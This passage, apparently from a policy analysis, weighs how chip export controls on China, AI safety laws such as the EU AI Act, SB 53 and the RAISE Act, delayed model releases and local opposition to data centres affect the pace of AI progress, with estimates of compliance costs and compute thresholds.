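More efficient methods are unlikely to make up for China's loss of chips for long, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much of what they discover and American firms can apply it to far more chips. If a Chinese firm halves the computing power a model needs, it gains on its rivals until they adopt the method, and then the gap is again as large as the difference in chips. The rest of the world keeps the improvement, so chip scarcity in China could in principle speed up progress elsewhere.

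### Did the controls create a Chinese chip industry?

Domestic chip production could be a more lasting gain, since the factories and expertise would remain if the controls ended. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the controls spurred the growth of China's chip industry. Keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market, much as China's sourcing rule did for its battery makers. Demand for Huawei's chips is strong. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026 and that the price of the 950PR has risen by about 20%, partly because DeepSeek chose to run V4 on Huawei chips.

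On the other side, the Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that selling American chips to China would hardly slow Huawei down, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports this, since China protected its chip makers even when Washington allowed the sales. Huawei had also launched its first Ascend chip in 2018, four years before the controls. But Beijing might have been less determined without the controls, and after seeing Washington ban the H20, allow it again and then close the overseas data centres, it has good reason not to rely on American supplies.

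Battery makers could also buy the best machinery, but SMIC can't. More orders for Huawei produce more experience only if SMIC has the tools and Huawei has the memory chips to fill them. The controls on chips therefore strengthen China's incentive to build its own chip industry, while the controls on tools make that industry harder to build.

The Rhodium Group's scenarios give an idea of what is at stake. They estimate how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms in 2030:

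| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with supervised access to American chips | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict, with good enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

For any given growth in Chinese chip production, strict controls leave a larger gap than looser ones. Even if strict controls were the only reason production grew fast, as critics might argue, the gap would be fivefold, the same as with looser controls and slow growth. On these figures, strict controls would not backfire before 2030. They could afterwards if China had built a large chip industry, because it would keep gaining and the United States would have lost its leverage.

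### One country's delay and the world's frontier

American firms have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Slowing Chinese firms therefore hasn't directly delayed when the world's best model reaches a given capability. It may even have made that happen slightly sooner, since Nvidia can sell American buyers the chips it can't sell in China while demand exceeds supply. Like the American tariffs on solar panels, the controls mainly affect buyers in one country.

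The controls could slow frontier AI development indirectly if a larger lead made American firms or the government more willing to slow down. Anthropic argues that the United States can pace its own development only if China slows down too, and the Rhodium Group notes that this is a case for the strictest possible controls. The opposite is just as plausible, since a country that is ahead may prefer to extend its lead. Frontier AI development in the United States has so far sped up while the controls have been in force.

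The Chinese lag is also a poor guide to what a worldwide limit on computing power would do. Chinese firms make up for missing chips by copying methods and outputs from competitors that have plenty. If a treaty restricted every leading developer, nobody would be far enough ahead to copy from, so the same percentage cut in computing power could delay progress considerably more than it has in China. Smuggling is more directly relevant to a treaty, which would have to track the same kind of chips in many more countries. Smugglers got the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of H100s into China despite US controls.

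## AI safety laws, delayed releases and limits on data centres

Export controls mostly slow companies that are already behind, but safety laws apply to the leading developers, so they could directly slow progress at the frontier. The main laws make developers test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but none caps the size of a training run or orders a company to stop.

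Nobody has yet measured how AI safety laws, delayed releases and limits on data centres affect the pace of AI progress. The leading American developers all face much the same rules, so there is no unregulated group to compare them with. Progress sped up in 2026 while several of the rules were taking effect, which makes a large slowdown unlikely. A small one would be hard to detect, because progress might have been even faster without the rules.

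### What the main rules require, and of whom

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all of these developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against attack, according to *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Houthoff.

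Since August 2026, the EU has been able to enforce these duties by inspecting models, restricting their sale and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

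The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risks as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

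New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds and much of the same language. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists the main differences. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a new state office can write further rules, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

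Neither state makes developers hire an outside auditor. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required one from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by independent board members. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

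The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the following, as set out by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Its own staff team for checking the safety of models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
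| Minimum company standards for these controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline, so a bad audit would never delay a model's release.

### Legal thresholds based on training compute

Lawmakers want to regulate the most capable models, but capability is hard to measure before a model exists. They therefore use training compute, which a developer can estimate in advance:

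training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × calculations per chip per second

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours on H100s. At about 5.6 × 10^14 calculations per second per chip, that is 5 × 10^26 calculations, five times the American states' threshold of 10^26 and 50 times the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Developers take on duties when a model crosses either threshold, but neither threshold limits the model's size. In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk, though the developer can contest this. The law firm Steptoe notes that developers may have to notify the Commission before training ends, because they plan in advance how much computing power they will use.

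A fixed threshold covers more models every year. The first model above 10^26 was Grok 3, in February 2025. On current trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. But as algorithms improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Commission can change its threshold and accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability.

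California counts the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, as well as the original training run. This closes an obvious loophole but still leaves out most research compute. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion of spending on research compute in 2024 went to the final training of released models. A law with such a threshold therefore works quite differently from the proposed caps on research compute.

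### Compliance costs next to training costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what a strict draft of the EU's rules would add to the cost of a model trained with 10^26 calculations. Internal evaluations would cost €644,000, external ones €410,000, and documentation and quality management €360,000, for a total of about €1.4 million. The Future Society favours stricter rules, but some of its assumptions raise the estimate, such as San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation. The estimate covers only work beyond what developers already do.

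Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. At $1.15 to the euro, the compliance cost is $1.6 million, so

compliance cost / training cost = 1.6 / 490 = 0.3%

Training budgets for leading models grow about 3.5-fold a year. If a company took the $1.6 million out of its training budget, its training spending would reach any given level about a day later than it otherwise would.

Critics of regulation give higher figures, but not always for the same thing. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used language models to estimate how many hours a developer would need to comply with a draft of the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Language models are a weak source, but even the highest estimate is less than a year's work for two full-time employees. *Computational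 Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some types of AI system, and up to 17% of a system's total cost.

| Estimate | Cost | Share of Grok 4's training cost | Delay if it comes out of the training budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society, for a 10^26 model | $1.6 million | 0.3% | 1 day |
| Rinehart's highest figure, at $300 an hour | $0.8 million | 0.2% | Half a day |
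| €400,000 for some AI systems | $0.5 million | 0.1% | 7 hours |
| 17% of total cost, applied to Grok 4 | $83 million | 17% | Just under 2 months |

The last row is hypothetical. A €400,000 compliance bill is 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million system, but the bill would not grow 200-fold for a model that costs 200 times as much. Compliance costs are mostly fixed, so they matter for small firms but hardly affect the largest.

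The delay from safety evaluations may matter more than their cost. The Future Society assumes that a team of five would need more than five months for the internal evaluations of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the team started only after training ended, the evaluations could delay the release by that long. But the work amounts to 27 person-months, and a leading developer can shorten the delay by assigning more people or starting earlier.

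Developers would do much of this safety work without the laws. According to SB 53, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, and the law lets them comply by using the documents they already publish with new models. It mainly prevents these companies from weakening their existing practices, so the cost it adds is smaller than the total cost of their safety work.

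### What a data protection law did to apps and investment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted the use of personal data since May 2018, provides the closest causal evidence on digital regulation and innovation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the regulation led about a third of the available apps to leave and that new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

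They then used a structural model of app demand and entry to compare the long run with and without the regulation. Total app use and the benefit to consumers were both about a third lower with the regulation. The loss is so large because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also removes some future hits. The main weakness is the comparison, because app makers anywhere can have European users. The result therefore relies heavily on the timing of the change.

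*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) has a clearer comparison group. It compares investment in young European technology firms with investment in American ones before and after the rules took effect. The number of deals and the money per deal both fell for European firms relative to American firms, by 17.6% and 39.6% in an early version of the study. Some of the money may have moved to American firms, in which case the gap between the two regions would overstate the worldwide loss of investment.

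Both studies find effects far larger than one would expect from a compliance cost of 0.3%, so compliance costs can be a poor guide to a rule's full effect. But GDPR affected a very different industry. Many apps earn so little that even a small fixed cost can make them unprofitable, and some depended on the personal data that the regulation restricted. The AI laws put their heaviest duties on a few companies with enormous budgets and don't restrict their main source of revenue.

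The GDPR results carry over better to small firms that build products on top of AI models. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI will affect many of these firms, but some of the rules won't apply until December 2027 and others not until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The rules could reduce the number of European AI products without slowing development of the most capable models.

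### Delaying a release or delaying a capability

A rule can keep a finished model from the public while its developer goes on using it. Public models then lag behind the developer's own, but research continues at much the same pace. In 2023, for example, Google delayed opening its chatbot Bard to EU users until about two months after most other countries, following questions from the Irish data protection regulator, but the delay didn't change the model itself.

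Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a more important case. In April 2026, the company gave the model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. They used it to secure their software. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

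The public therefore waited about two months for a model of this class. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Even with the wait, the public got a model of this class about five months earlier than the trend implied, although safeguards blocked part of this ability. Anthropic restricted the release voluntarily, so the case shows the effect of a delay, but not of a law.

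A government review before release could have a similar effect. A June 2026 executive order lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if developers agree (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). In September, a group of policy advocates organised by ARI (2026) was still asking the White House to publish the framework for these reviews.

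If every model came out a month late, the lag would stay at one month. Time horizons have recently doubled every four months. At that pace, a one-month delay would shorten the best public model's time horizon by about 16%, and a 90-day delay would shorten it by about 40%.

Late releases could still slow research somewhat. The developer loses revenue it could have spent on chips, and competitors have to wait to learn from the model. This second effect may be larger for companies that rely on distillation, as several Chinese firms do. The main danger for forecasters is mistaking later releases for slower progress, since most capability measurements cover only models that outsiders can use.

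### How long voluntary limits last

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited the decision in a November statement that called Anthropic unsafe, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

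We can't tell from one case how long such promises usually last, but companies have a clear incentive to abandon them. A company that pauses alone bears all the losses from pausing, while competitors carry on and may overtake it. The promise is easy to keep while models are weak but becomes much harder to keep once a pause seems likely, so a forecaster should expect companies to reconsider it at about the time it would begin to matter.

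The White House accord may be more durable because six competitors made the same promises and because audits are cheap. But it requires much less, since a company can keep every promise in it without delaying the training of its next model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Local limits on data centres

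Some limits on computing power have nothing to do with AI safety. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, as Capital B reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

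We can't tell from the number of measures how much capacity they affect, because some block a particular project while others only make future construction harder. But a single project can be large. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where Applied Digital had announced a 280-megawatt campus. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is enough power for about 200,000 H100s, which could do all the computation for Grok 4 in seven weeks.

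Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition to data centres, had counted $18 billion of blocked American projects and $46 billion of delayed ones by March 2025. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed over the following three months. These totals exaggerate the loss of computing power, because a delayed data centre may still open and developers can build a rejected one elsewhere.

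Developers can often move easily, since most of these limits cover one town or county and training runs don't have to take place near customers. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a planned data centre called Project Blue. The developer kept the site and went ahead under county rules with a design that needed less water.

But a developer that moves can wait months for new permits and grid connections. If local limits removed a tenth of the computing power that leading developers would otherwise have, they would reach any given level of compute less than a month late, with compute growing fivefold a year. Losing a quarter would delay them by about two months. These delays stay fixed only if compute keeps growing at its old rate. If opposition spread until suitable sites with enough electricity became scarce, growth would slow and the delay would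 get longer every year.

Local limits on data centres could therefore slow AI more than the safety laws, which barely affect its supply of computing power. But they would be a clumsy way to slow it, because they apply equally to data centres that train frontier models and those that store personal photos, and they may push some projects to countries where American regulators have less influence.

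### Audits and safeguards as a market

Safety rules can also create demand for safety technology, as pollution laws did for scrubbers. A company that must evaluate its models has a reason to pay for better tests, and specialist firms can sell the same tests to several developers. Mythos suggests that developers also have an incentive to improve their safeguards, because good enough safeguards can let them sell a model sooner instead of holding it back.

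The market for external evaluations is small so far. The Future Society estimates that an evaluation costs €410,000 per model, so evaluating 30 models above 10^26 FLOP would bring in about €12 million, and evaluating 200 models about €82 million. Only some of this would be new demand, because developers already pay for some outside testing.

There is no good evidence yet that audits are getting cheaper. The Future Society noted in 2023 that universities and non-profit groups did most external evaluations, so there were few market prices. It expected a mature market to develop more systematic procedures, similar to those for product audits in other industries. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that software will have to take over much of the work because people can't keep up with AI systems by hand, but this is a proposal, not evidence that costs have fallen.

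Going from 30 evaluated models to 200 means about 2.7 doublings of experience. If auditors learned as fast as scrubber makers, at 11% per doubling, the same audit would cost roughly 27% less. But audits will change as models grow. The Future Society assumed that external evaluation would cost three times as much for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP as for one trained with 10^25, and leading developers increase their training compute tenfold about every 17 months. The cost of auditing each new model could therefore keep rising even as auditors improve, much as nuclear plants became more expensive while the firms designing them learned.

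Common standards would help auditors reuse their methods, and the companies in the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to develop some. To track costs, analysts will also need auditors to publish what they charge for a fixed set of tests. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a price changed because auditing became cheaper or because the amount of work changed.
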